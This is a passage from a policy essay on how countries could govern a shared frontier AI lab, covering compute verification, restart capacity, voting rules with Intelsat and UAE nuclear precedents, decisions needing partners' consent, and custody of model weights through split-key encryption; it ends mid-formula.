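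Data-centre operators would then report large computing jobs. Belfield describes one way to check their reports, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the owner's secrets. However, the members need to know whether chips are training a model or only running one, and this test cannot distinguish the two. A chip running a model for a hospital would also be busy. A partner could also divide a run among several sites, as Project Tapestry has done on a small scale, or rent chips in a country outside the agreement.

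Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the registry and the usage reports. Scher and colleagues would give them continuous physical access until chips with tamper-resistant monitoring become available. Governments may resist this, since the same building could be handling requests from a defence ministry. If inspectors visited only once a year, a gigafactory could finish a forbidden run between visits. The agreement should therefore allow visits at short notice, including to sites that a partner has not declared.

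People are the remaining source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview a good share of those in any one country. Whistleblowers could report a hidden project that uses no registered chips. But a researcher may regard such a project as patriotic, or face prison for revealing it. Each partner would have to change its secrecy laws so that its citizens could lawfully report a breach to the other partners.

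These methods work best together, because anyone hiding a large training run would have to evade all of them for months. They can only detect secret violations, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prevent a government from breaking the agreement openly.

### How quickly a partner could restart

A partner could keep every promise and still be able to return to frontier training quickly if it had its old code, a team working on smaller models and a large inference cluster. None of this violates a compute limit, and inspectors may see nothing wrong.

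Restart capacity makes joining safer for the partner. In the earlier calculation, a partner with an outside option worth 35 ended at minus 50 if the guarantees failed. Suppose that this loss came from two years without a frontier model, the time Leicht expects a new coalition to need, and that it shrinks in proportion to the restart time. All the numbers are again illustrative. A working lab is still worth 100, which leaves 55 after the membership cost of 10 and the outside option of 35. The highest acceptable risk is 55 divided by the difference between 100 and the result on failure:

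| What the partner keeps | Restart time | Result if the guarantees fail, before the membership cost | Highest acceptable risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 24 months | −50 | 55 ÷ 150 = 37% |
| Chips and a small team | 12 months | −25 | 55 ÷ 125 = 44% |
| Chips, a full team and current code | 6 months | −12.5 | 55 ÷ 112.5 = 49% |

The risk itself would probably fall too, because the other members gain less by cutting off a partner that can soon replace what it lost.

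A longer restart time, however, gives the others more time to respond. If they need four months to notice a restart, they have 20 months to respond when the restart takes 24 months, but only two when it takes six. A shorter restart time also means that they receive less in return for the lab's models, since the partner has given up less. A restart time of about a year looks like a reasonable compromise, if the partner declares its reserve team and the others can inspect it.

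Such a reserve has to be maintained. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them uncompetitive within a few years or even months. Researchers also fall behind on the best methods if they never train large models. The adaptation work that Abecassis and colleagues recommend would preserve some of these skills, so a negotiator who secures this work for national firms also shortens the restart time.

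The members cannot make restart times very long without removing the chips. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing AI chips and the factories that supply them disappeared. But a partner that fears losing access to the shared models will want chips at home to run them, and it could later use the same chips to train its own.

### The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium

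The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made a comparable promise in nuclear energy. It signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in January 2009, and the two governments then reopened it mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing. They signed the final text that May (U.S. House of Representatives, *Agreement for Cooperation*, 2009). Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the same technology can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Reprocessing recovers plutonium from used fuel.

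The UAE promised not to possess facilities for either process and not to engage in activities "relating to" them on its territory. This promise is much broader than a compute limit, which doesn't restrict research. Before receiving any American nuclear exports under the agreement, the UAE also had to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers to look for undeclared activities.

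In return, the UAE got a 30-year framework for buying American reactors, equipment and fuel, and a commitment that the United States would "endeavor" to ensure a reliable fuel supply. If the UAE enriches uranium, the United States may stop cooperating, demand its equipment back and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The UAE has no matching right if the fuel doesn't arrive, because violating the supply clause doesn't trigger these remedies. The ban continues after the agreement ends for as long as usable American-supplied material or equipment remains in the country.

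The UAE also obtained a clause confirming that its terms would be no less favourable than those the United States gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE may ask for the details and for consultations about amending its own agreement. It does not receive the better terms automatically, and any amendment needs American consent.

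Other states have been less willing to accept a lasting ban. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia made similar pledges in preliminary arrangements with Washington in 2008, according to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit. But the association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) finds that Saudi Arabia's new agreement offers a path to enrichment of up to 20%, possibly with American technology, and doesn't require the country to adopt the Additional Protocol. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of its commercial viability. The agreement should enter into force later in December 2026.

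The UAE was still not enriching uranium in July, according to Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's opinion article *US-Saudi nuclear deal* warns that the UAE may now want to. The UAE appears to have good grounds for invoking its equal-treatment clause, but it may not learn everything that Saudi Arabia received. The Saudi agreement comes with two classified side letters, which the Arms Control Association thinks probably cover enrichment, and Washington has to share details with the UAE only as far as American law and US agreements with Saudi Arabia allow.

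A shared lab's founding agreement needs a stronger version of this clause. If one member gets permission for larger training runs, every other member should automatically get the same permission within a fixed period, and the members should ban secret side letters. Even then, a partner with an existing lab would take a bigger risk than the UAE did. The UAE had no enrichment plant to close and could buy fuel from several countries, whereas very few suppliers offer frontier models.

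### When partners should stop

The UAE's ban applied from the day the agreement entered into force, before American supplies were due. If partners in a shared lab also accepted a ban from the first day, they might spend two years with neither a national frontier model nor a shared one. If the ban began only after the lab had produced a frontier model, each partner would have a reason to keep its best researchers and chips at home, and the lab might never produce one.

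The existing proposals favour gradual change. Belfield would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it goes well and only then fold in the remaining projects. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency measures, since arms control has usually developed in stages. A shared lab could combine these ideas in three steps:

1. On signature, every member registers its chips, declares its large training runs and starts no run bigger than its biggest so far.
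2. When the shared cluster opens, researchers and public money move to the lab, and each national programme shrinks to an agreed reserve.
3. Once the lab has supplied every partner with a frontier model for a year, the full limit takes effect.

The last step needs a test that nobody can manipulate. For example, outside evaluators could compare the lab's model with the best ones on sale and require it to be no more than six months behind. They should test the version that partners receive, because the lead state might otherwise keep a better one for itself. A year of supply is better evidence than a single delivery, although it cannot prove that supply will continue.

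Partners may still stall at the second step, when they have to hand over their best people. The lab could respond by giving each member access in proportion to what it has transferred.

### Whether the lead state is bound too

Forethought's ban covers every member, including the United States. In practice it would restrict the United States much less than its partners, partly because of its votes and partly because the American companies working for the project could resume national work almost at once if the agreement collapsed. A partner might need a year or two.

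A lead state that accepted no ban would be even more dangerous. It could keep its strongest researchers and newest chips in a national lab and leave the shared lab a generation behind. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States then excluded them from its decisions and, after the war, denied them access to the bomb.

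A partner should therefore refuse a full ban unless the lead state accepts the same one for its companies as well as its government. Exceptions for American firms should require the partners' consent. Washington seems very unlikely to agree to this at present, given how much American companies are investing in their own models. If it refuses, a partner can offer a smaller promise, such as withholding public money from rival projects. The partner would leave its private developers free and keep a reserve team that could restart within months.

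The same principle applies to a shared lab that doesn't include the United States. If France kept supporting Mistral's frontier training while smaller members closed their own programmes, those members would have only the shared lab they were paying for, while France would also have Mistral.

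## Set the voting weights and the decisions that need partners' consent

A lead state that signs the same ban as its partners can still exempt itself if its own votes decide who gets an exception. Before accepting a voting rule, partners should check how many votes each member has and which decisions are reserved, meaning they require either a supermajority or the consent of named members.

### Ways of counting votes

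The simplest rule gives each member one vote and lets the majority decide, as in most UN agencies. Small partners would like this, but the United States would be unlikely to pay half the cost of a nine-member lab for a ninth of the votes. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting. Forethought calls the overview a rough note and took much of it from conversations with language models, so a drafter should check its details against the treaties.

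Unanimity gives every member a veto. Small organisations and security organisations such as NATO tend to use it, and governments join more readily when nobody can outvote them. But it slows decisions. If each of nine members independently had a 90% chance of supporting a typical proposal, all nine would agree on only 39% of proposals, while at least six would agree on 99%. Real governments influence one another, and a lone objector often gives way, but a member whose approval the lab needs for its next model could demand something unrelated in return.

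Giving partners votes in proportion to their contributions makes it easier to recruit the largest payer. The International Monetary Fund works roughly this way, with votes that depend on the size of each economy. Changing the quotas that determine those votes requires 85% of the total vote. The United States has more than 15%, so it can block any cut in its own share, and Forethought reports that the 85% rule is currently holding up a redistribution. Because a frontier lab's costs rise so quickly, its partners would also worry about losing voting share. If a partner paid $4 billion of the first $100 billion and could afford only $4 billion of the next $200 billion, its share of the votes would fall from 4% to 2.7%.

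A double majority sets one threshold for the number of members in support and another for their combined size. Most laws that the European Commission proposes need the support of 55% of EU states, representing 65% of the population. At least four states must vote against a law to block it, so the three largest cannot block one alone. A shared lab could require two-thirds of the members and two-thirds of the votes weighted by contribution.

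Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would allocate votes through a company's shares instead. Private investors and governments around the world could buy into an "AGI Corp", perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Each share would carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. Everyone might be able to buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The 1,000-vote shares could go to key parties as founder shares. Similar arrangements already exist, and Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, report that dual-class structures have become more common among US firms going public, although they remain contentious.

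Bostrom's vote numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a partner should check how many votes each class of share carries. If 90% of the shares carried one vote each, 9.9% carried ten and 0.1% carried a thousand, the owners of that last 0.1% would have 35% of the votes, enough to block anything that needed two-thirds. A government that owned 20% of the company, all in one-vote shares, would have 7% of the votes.

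Bostrom prefers shares because established property law may be more dependable than a new treaty. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell, but it could still block a product or halt development. This is a serious weakness for a partner that has closed its own lab. The export control of June 2026 took nothing from Anthropic's shareholders, but an allied government with shares would still have lost access to the models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. Shares would give a partner some of the profits, but the partner would still need a treaty to restrain the host.

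### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

If three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51, the first member needs the support of either of the others. The member with 1 vote is as useful to it as the member with 49. If the first member gains one more vote, it can decide everything alone and the other two lose all influence.

The Banzhaf index, the power index used here, measures this. It is calculated by listing every group of members that could pass a decision and counting, for each member, the groups that could no longer pass it if that member left. A member's power is its count divided by the total for all members. In the example, the groups that could pass a decision are the first member with either of the others, and all three together. The first member is essential to all three groups and each of the others to one, so their power is 60%, 20% and 20%.

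The index treats every group as equally likely to form, ignoring alliances and threats. A partner should therefore use it to find out whether its votes can ever matter, and then consider how the other partners are likely to behave.

### What Intelsat's members could block

Intelsat, the satellite consortium of the 1960s, is the best-documented case of a dominant country giving its allies some control over a strategic technology. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose a joint one mainly to gain influence and prestige in the Cold War and to avoid giving AT&T a monopoly.

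Each member's share of the votes equalled its share of the costs. The annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Newcomers could take up to 17% in total, which would reduce every other member's share proportionally, so the American share could fall no lower than 50.6%. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1% and the floor at 50.5%, but the same reduction would take 60.1% to just below half, so the annex is the better guide.

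The United States could decide ordinary matters alone if partners with at least 8.5% of the votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the support of partners with another 12.5%. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges, newcomers' quotas and recommendations to amend the operating terms. If the members could not agree on a satellite type, budget, contract or launch within 60 days, support from partners with another 8.5% was enough, as long as the decision served the first satellites or the initial goal of global coverage.

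Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them. Washington had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans. Treating the fifteen European signatories as one member gives these results for the original quotas:

| Member | Votes | Power over ordinary decisions | Over reserved decisions, first 60 days | Over the same decisions after 60 days, where the lower margin applied |
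|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 100% | 50% | 47% |
| Europe | 30.5% | 0% | 50% | 37% |
| Canada | 3.75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Australia | 2.75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Japan | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A united Europe could therefore delay a launch contract for two months, after which the United States could go ahead with the other three. Britain, France and West Germany could not block a reserved decision by themselves, because they had 20.6% together and blocking one took more than 26.5%.

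In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The rules may have forced the Americans to find terms the others could accept, or the others may have seen little point in voting against a country that could wait 60 days.

Besides votes, the allies received satellite service, a return on their capital and the right to own their ground stations. Their firms won contracts in rough proportion to their countries' shares when price, quality and timing were comparable. Members could use inventions and technical data from the contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the data did not cover rockets. The manager had to give any member's representative the information they requested and needed to do their job. Partners in a shared lab should copy that clause, because a majority cannot override it in a particular case.

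They also secured a promise to renegotiate. Under the definitive terms, which took effect in 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT, the American company that had managed Intelsat and cast the American votes, lost its management role after a transition that ended in 1979. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) added an assembly in which every state had one vote and substantive matters needed a two-thirds majority. According to Forethought's overview, the new board could pass a substantive decision with two-thirds of the votes or with the support of all but three governors. Because of the second route, a member with 40% of the votes could not block a decision alone.

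Partners in a frontier lab should not count on a similar improvement in their bargaining position. Everyone at Intelsat expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position later, but a partner that closes its AI programme will probably see its position weaken. It should have the later voting shares written into the first agreement, with binding dates for when they take effect. Intelsat's founders aimed to have the definitive terms in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim agreement continued until its replacement was ready, and the United States kept its majority for three more years. Forethought's draft for AI allows interim terms to last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the members would already have decided how to build and deploy AGI while the United States held the majority.

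### Forethought's 52%

In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%, or just under 2% each on average. Countries in good standing, which have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members, would share 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

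Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. Forethought intends this, both to make the plan acceptable in Washington and to keep decisions quick. Major decisions need two-thirds, and the United States could block every one of them. Whether its partners could block anything depends on who buys the 23%:

| What happens to the 23% | Votes in use | US share | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
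|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Countries buy 10, companies buy 13 | 87 | 59.8% | 6 |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies buy all of it, and the 10% does not vote | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If companies bought all the equity on offer, the United States would pass the two-thirds test by itself. It could also do so on the lab's first day, because under Forethought's plan the equity would be sold in stages, and unsold shares would presumably carry no votes. Finally, it could pass alone because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and nearly every country's share of the 10% would be smaller than that.

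A member with two-thirds of the votes could also amend the treaty alone. Forethought lists amendments among the major decisions, and the draft text requires only a two-thirds vote to pass them. With that share, the United States could remove any right its partners had negotiated.

Another condition in Forethought's summary would prevent this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, that means six, so the United States would need five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block it. If companies bought the whole 23%, this condition would reduce the American share of power over major decisions from 100% to 25%, give each of the other founders 9%, and leave the countries sharing the 10% with none. The index understates the American position, however, because only the United States would have a veto.

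The draft treaty omits the founders' condition, so a government that signed it as written would lose its main protection. This looks like an oversight, since Forethought presents the draft as a plain-English version of the same proposal. The treaty should include the condition and apply it to amendments as well. Drafters should also measure the two-thirds against all the equity, including shares that are unsold or belong to companies, so that the American 52% could never become two-thirds just because others had no vote.

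Counting founders also protects a partner that cannot afford the next cluster, because it still counts as one of the nine even if its share of the equity shrinks.

### A coalition without the United States

A lab without the United States may simply acquire a different lead state. Suppose, for illustration, that the EU pays 60% and votes as one member, and that five other countries pay the rest. On ordinary decisions the EU would be as dominant as the United States in Forethought's plan. Here is the effect of two possible rules for reserved decisions:

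| Member | Votes | Power if two-thirds of the votes are needed | Power if four of the six members must also agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 60% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 13% | 10% | 13% |
| Britain | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| Canada | 6% | 5% | 13% |
| South Korea | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| Australia | 5% | 5% | 13% |

Under the first rule, the EU needs the support of only Japan, only Britain, or any two of the others, so it can usually choose the partner that demands the least. Under the second, it has to persuade three partners. It keeps its veto under both. The members could remove that veto for some matters by adopting Intelsat's later rule, which let all members but one carry a decision. The EU is unlikely to accept this for a budget it mostly paid for, but it might for inspections.

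If the EU states voted separately, nobody would have a majority, and the lab might be unable to decide anything. ITER, the international fusion project, has a similar distribution of votes. By Forethought's count, Europe has 45.6% and six other members have 9.1% each. But ITER needs unanimity for its budget, changes in cost-sharing and new members. A frontier lab with those rules might take months to agree to buy chips that its American competitors were already installing.

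Washington could also exploit such rules. To stall the lab, it would need to win over only a blocking minority, the smallest group of members that can stop a decision. Under a unanimity rule, one government that wants an exemption from export controls would be enough. A coalition without the United States should therefore require partners' consent for fewer decisions than a US-led lab would, and it should take at least three members to block one.

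### Which decisions to reserve

A consent requirement lets a partner block a decision it opposes, but does not help when the partner needs something to happen. Forethought lists deployment as a major decision, presumably so that the United States cannot release a dangerous model over its allies' objections. But the same rule would let the United States withhold a finished model from those allies indefinitely.

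Access for members therefore needs to be automatic unless a vote blocks it. The World Trade Organization handles trade disputes in a similar way, with a final ruling taking effect unless all the members agree to reject it. In a shared lab, every partner could receive a model once it had passed agreed tests, unless a large majority voted to hold it back from everyone, including the lead state.

The following rules would suit a US-led lab with nine founders. "Joint consent" means approval by holders of two-thirds of all the equity and by six of the nine founders.

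| Decision | Rule | If the members do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Joint consent to a yearly programme; managers start the runs in it | Runs no larger than last year's may continue |
| Deploying a model to members | Automatic after agreed tests, unless there is joint consent to hold it back | Members receive the model |
| Deploying a model to the public | Joint consent | Only members use it |
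| Publishing the weights | Every founder | The weights stay secret |
| Changing the model's behavioural rules | Joint consent; every founder for a rule that favours one member | The old rules stay |
| Military use | Joint consent to common rules; no vote on single operations | Members keep to the uses already permitted |
| Admitting a member | Joint consent, with a cap on newcomers' total share | The applicant stays out |

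Publishing the model weights should require every partner's consent because it can't be undone. Some partners may want the weights published as insurance against being cut off, and this rule would frustrate them. They should instead ask to share custody of the encrypted weights.

The behavioural rules determine which requests the model refuses and whose interests it serves. Forethought suggests they should prevent the model from being loyal to any one country or person. The US commerce secretary's talk of "alignment" with US interests after the June cut-off shows why. Managers will need to change minor rules every week, so only the fundamental ones should require a vote of the members. Every member should be able to read all the rules, since a hidden instruction would make that vote worthless.

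Forethought's list does not mention military use. If military use counts as an ordinary decision, the United States would decide it alone and could forbid an ally to use the model for its own defence. A vote on each operation would be no better, because no large military power would ask New Zealand's permission before acting, or reveal its plans to get it. The members can instead agree on general rules in advance, such as which kinds of weapon the model may help to operate. The founding agreement should prohibit using the model against another member, so that the prohibition does not depend on a later vote.

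Forethought's draft admits any applicant willing to pay and follow the rules unless two-thirds vote to exclude it. Easy entry suited a satellite network, which became more useful with every country it reached. But each new member of a frontier lab is another place secrets can leak from, so the burden should fall on those who want to admit it. A cap like Intelsat's 17% would also prevent a lead state from diluting its critics' votes by admitting friendly states.

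Starting runs is missing from Forethought's list too, although a supermajority would have to approve the project's general policy for scaling up safely. The list also omits calls for more money. Intelsat's rules on this are worth copying. No amendment to its operating terms could impose a new financial obligation on a member without that member's consent. A member could decline to pay beyond the original estimate of 200 million dollars, and the others could then take over its part and the corresponding votes.

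### Refusing to start a run or halting it

Partners may want a veto over each training run. A veto before the run starts wastes no electricity or chip time, and it is also fairly easy to enforce. Belfield describes chips that would begin a frontier run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Developers would still have to build this feature into the most advanced chips.

But Belfield notes that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even after deployment. A veto at the start therefore rests on forecasts, and a member can easily use it to bargain over something else. Meanwhile, the lab would fall behind competitors outside the agreement.

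The lab tests the model at set points during training. If the model shows a listed danger, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, a right to halt lets a few members stop the run. The lab saves the unfinished weights and can resume from them, so a pause loses time but not completed work. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic reportedly pays for one cluster, each idle day would cost about $40 million.

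Members could also misuse this right, since enough short halts amount to a veto. A reasonable version might let any three founders stop a run once, for 30 days, on grounds listed in the agreement. A longer halt would need a majority of the founders. The lead state should have only one vote here, like everyone else, because a country whose companies compete with the lab might use extra votes to keep it idle.

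A vote to halt a training run is harder to enforce than a refusal to approve one. By the time the members vote, a partly trained and possibly dangerous model already exists, and the host state may decide to finish it. Partners would have to be able to stop the machines physically, or at least verify that they had stopped. If they can do neither, they should insist on approving each run larger than the yearly programme allows before it starts, and accept the delays.

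### Deadlock, emergencies and managers

Intelsat's 60-day rule was one way to break a deadlock, but it favoured the United States, which needed fewer allies after the wait. A shared lab could reasonably lower the threshold after a delay for votes on budgets and training programmes, for instance from six founders to five after three weeks. Sixty days would be too long when a frontier run takes only a few months. The threshold should never fall for votes on publishing weights, military rules or amendments, because a lead state that could wait three weeks for a lower threshold would have little reason to compromise. If the members cannot agree on a budget, last year's should continue so that the lab can pay its staff.

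If someone is stealing the weights or the model is attacking computers outside the lab, the director must be able to suspend the model at once, without waiting for a vote. This emergency power should cover only suspension, and each suspension should end after seven days unless the members extend it by joint consent. A suspension should apply to all members equally, so that the lead state cannot use an emergency to cut off its partners while it keeps using the model.

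If this rule had applied to the June cut-off, the United States could have pressed for an immediate suspension, but the members would have seen the evidence within a week, and five of the other eight founders would have had to agree for the suspension to continue. However, a vote of the lab's board cannot overrule an American export control unless the United States changes its law to give the treaty priority.

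The members cannot run the lab by voting, so its managers should make most decisions. Intelsat's manager needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000, which was 0.25% of the system's estimated cost. The same percentage of Leicht's $500 billion figure would be $1.25 billion. A limit of that size would require board approval for the largest chip orders and leave hiring, experiments and most purchases to the managers.

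*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving a board of member states ultimate control of a European lab, with two independent expert boards to advise it, one on whether the work serves the lab's mission and the other on scaling and deployment. In a shared lab, such experts could decide whether a model had passed the tests for release to members, or whether the grounds for a halt existed. Governments would then have less opportunity to present a political objection as a technical one. For this to work, no member should be able to appoint a majority of the experts.

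Partners should also be careful about who manages the lab. COMSAT managed Intelsat and cast 61% of the votes. The contractor in Forethought's plan, probably an American company, would know far more about the models than the board that supervised it. At Intelsat, members could nominate technicians to help assess the designs. Partners in a shared lab should place their own researchers in the teams that train and test the models, so they do not have to rely on the contractor's reports.

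### Belfield's case against allied votes

Belfield thinks the allies are unlikely to get votes at all, because equal votes, unanimity and votes partly based on funding would all risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield instead expects the US government to notify and consult its allies and then decide for itself. The allies could still negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and withdraw if the project ignored them. Belfield calls these powers "voice" and "exit", terms borrowed from the economist Albert Hirschman. To keep the allies in the project, the United States would have to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept. It would also have to explain its reasons to several governments, which might prevent some reckless decisions.

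This may well be right as a prediction about Washington. Intelsat is evidence that the United States can accept binding limits even with a large technological lead, and gridlock does not seem to have been a problem at Intelsat. But satellites mattered less to the military than frontier AI does, and the armed forces had separate systems for their secrets. An American president who believed the lab was about to build AGI would have much stronger reasons to refuse such limits.

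Consultation is not enough, however, for a partner that has given up its own lab. Britain could give its views in June, and Washington still refused it an exemption. A partner's threat to leave works only if leaving would hurt the lead state more than the partner. After a few years, leaving would usually hurt the partner more, because the United States would already have the partner's money and many of its researchers.

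The Netherlands is in a better position because the most advanced chip factories depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML. It could join on Belfield's terms and still expect to be heard, as long as it had not given up control over those exports. Canada, which would mainly contribute researchers and energy, would have less to withhold once the researchers had moved. If Washington offers only consultation, Canada should keep its own programme or demand protections that do not depend on American goodwill.

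## Decide who holds the model weights

Holding the weights can protect a partner even if the lead state ignores the agreement. But every copy is a risk to the other members, because its holder could misuse it or pass it on. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the copy problem.

The members can choose among four arrangements. The last, split-key custody, encrypts the weights so that a set number of members must act together to unlock them. In the table, altering a model includes removing its refusals, and withholding it means stopping other members from using it.

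| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can alter it | Who can withhold it | Who could most easily steal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead state holds the only copy | The lead state, and partners it allows | The lead state | The lead state | Its own insiders, or hackers who break into its site |
| The lab holds the only copy under international guard | The lab, on behalf of all members | The lab's staff | The lab's managers, or the host state by force | The host state, or insiders |
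| Each partner has a sealed copy in a secure facility | Every partner | Nobody, unless someone breaks the seal | Nobody for a version already installed; the lab for updates | The partner itself, or hackers at the weakest site |
| Split-key custody | The operator of the machines, once enough members unlock the weights | The operator, if the machines' safeguards fail | Any group large enough to block unlocking | Whoever controls the machines while the model runs |

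### One guarded copy

Leaving the only copy of the weights with the lead state is cheap and gives thieves only one target. For partners, though, it is little better than buying access. In June 2026, Washington cut off its allies with one letter to Anthropic and did not have to seize anything.

The lab could instead hold the copy itself, with guards and engineers from several members. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a highly secure institution, supported jointly by its member states, that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. A mixed guard force would make a secret takeover difficult because several partners would have witnesses on site. The guards could not hold off the host state's army, but they might delay it long enough to erase the weights. The members would hesitate to erase them unless they had an encrypted copy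 elsewhere. An American host might not need soldiers, because an export control like the June letter could bar the foreign guards and engineers from the machines.

### American bombs on allied bases

The United States has long kept custody of the nuclear weapons it stations with NATO allies. By public estimates, American troops look after about 100 bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Pilots from several host countries train to deliver the bombs in their own aircraft, but they could deliver them only after the US president had released them.

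Custody was looser at first. In 1960, members of the US Congress who toured European bases found American nuclear bombs already loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe, so that anyone who seized a bomb would also need an American code to set it off.

The hosts can veto their own part in a nuclear attack by refusing to let their aircraft take off. They cannot stop the United States from using other weapons, and they cannot use a bomb that Washington will not release. Washington can also take the bombs back, as it did in 2001 when it withdrew the last ones from Greece. Britain had a stricter arrangement from 1959 to 1963 for 60 American Thor missiles. Launching one took a British officer's key and an American officer's key, so every launch needed both governments' consent.

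American custody probably helped persuade West Germany to do without its own bomb. But West Germany also had more than 200,000 American soldiers on its territory, which made it hard for Washington to abandon the country. A partner in a shared lab would have no comparable reassurance.

Coded locks also suit bombs better than models. A model that serves a government has to be unlocked all day, whereas a bomb stays locked until someone intends to use it. The theft of a model is also harder to notice, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

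### Sealed copies and Urenco's centrifuges

Urenco gives its customers more than NATO's hosts get. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up this uranium-enrichment company under a 1970 treaty, and they closely guard its centrifuge designs. Its manufacturing joint venture has supplied centrifuges to a French plant as "black boxes". The French operator runs them and keeps the enriched uranium, but may not open them or see the designs.

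The operator gained production on French soil, and the installed centrifuges could keep running for many years if the supplier refused to do any more business. But the operator did not gain the ability to copy, improve or replace them.

A sealed model could give a partner similar security, provided it kept working without regular permission from the lab. If the machines needed a new licence every month, the lab could switch the model off remotely, and the partner would have paid for a data centre without getting a guarantee. Belfield considers a related option, in which the lab transfers the model to a licensed body in each state. Either way, the partner would depend on the lab for new versions, and AI models go out of date much faster than centrifuges.

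A model is also harder to seal than a centrifuge. A centrifuge runs for years without anyone opening it, but a large AI cluster needs constant repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from suspected or confirmed hardware faults. If the partner's own technicians open the racks to replace parts, they have physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

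Breaking the seal would also yield results sooner, because someone who extracts the weights has a working model at once, while someone who opens a centrifuge still has to learn how to manufacture thousands of them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should put their controls in the hardware because anyone can distribute openly published weights instantly, which makes them more like encryption than centrifuges. Stolen weights can be distributed just as quickly, so the argument applies to them too.

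Urenco's centrifuge secrets did leak, but through an engineer rather than a sealed machine. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. Sealed copies of the model would likewise guard against the operators who receive them, but not against the people who build the model and know how it works.

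### How split keys work

Forethought would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founding members, so that six of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. In practice it is easier to divide the key than the weights, because under the usual method each share is as large as the secret. A key takes up 32 bytes, compared with two terabytes for the weights in the earlier example. The procedure would look like this:

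1. A secure computer at the lab generates a random key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The computer turns the key into nine shares, gives one to each founder and erases the key.
3. Each founder keeps its share in a tamper-resistant device on its own territory. Several countries store the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.
4. Once the members have authorised a use of the model, at least six founders check the machines that will run it and send them their shares.
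5. The machines rebuild the key, decrypt the weights and run the model.
6. When the permitted period ends, the machines erase the key and the decrypted weights. Running the model again takes six new approvals.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing for the second step. Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, but one point does not.

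Suppose the secret is 42 and any two members should be able to recover it. The computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as *y* = 42 + 5*x*, and gives each member one point on it. The first member gets 47 (at *x* = 1), the second 52 (at *x* = 2) and the third 57 (at *x* = 3). The members with 47 and 57 can draw the line through their points and read off 42. No member can do this alone, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

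To require six members, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine:

*y* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

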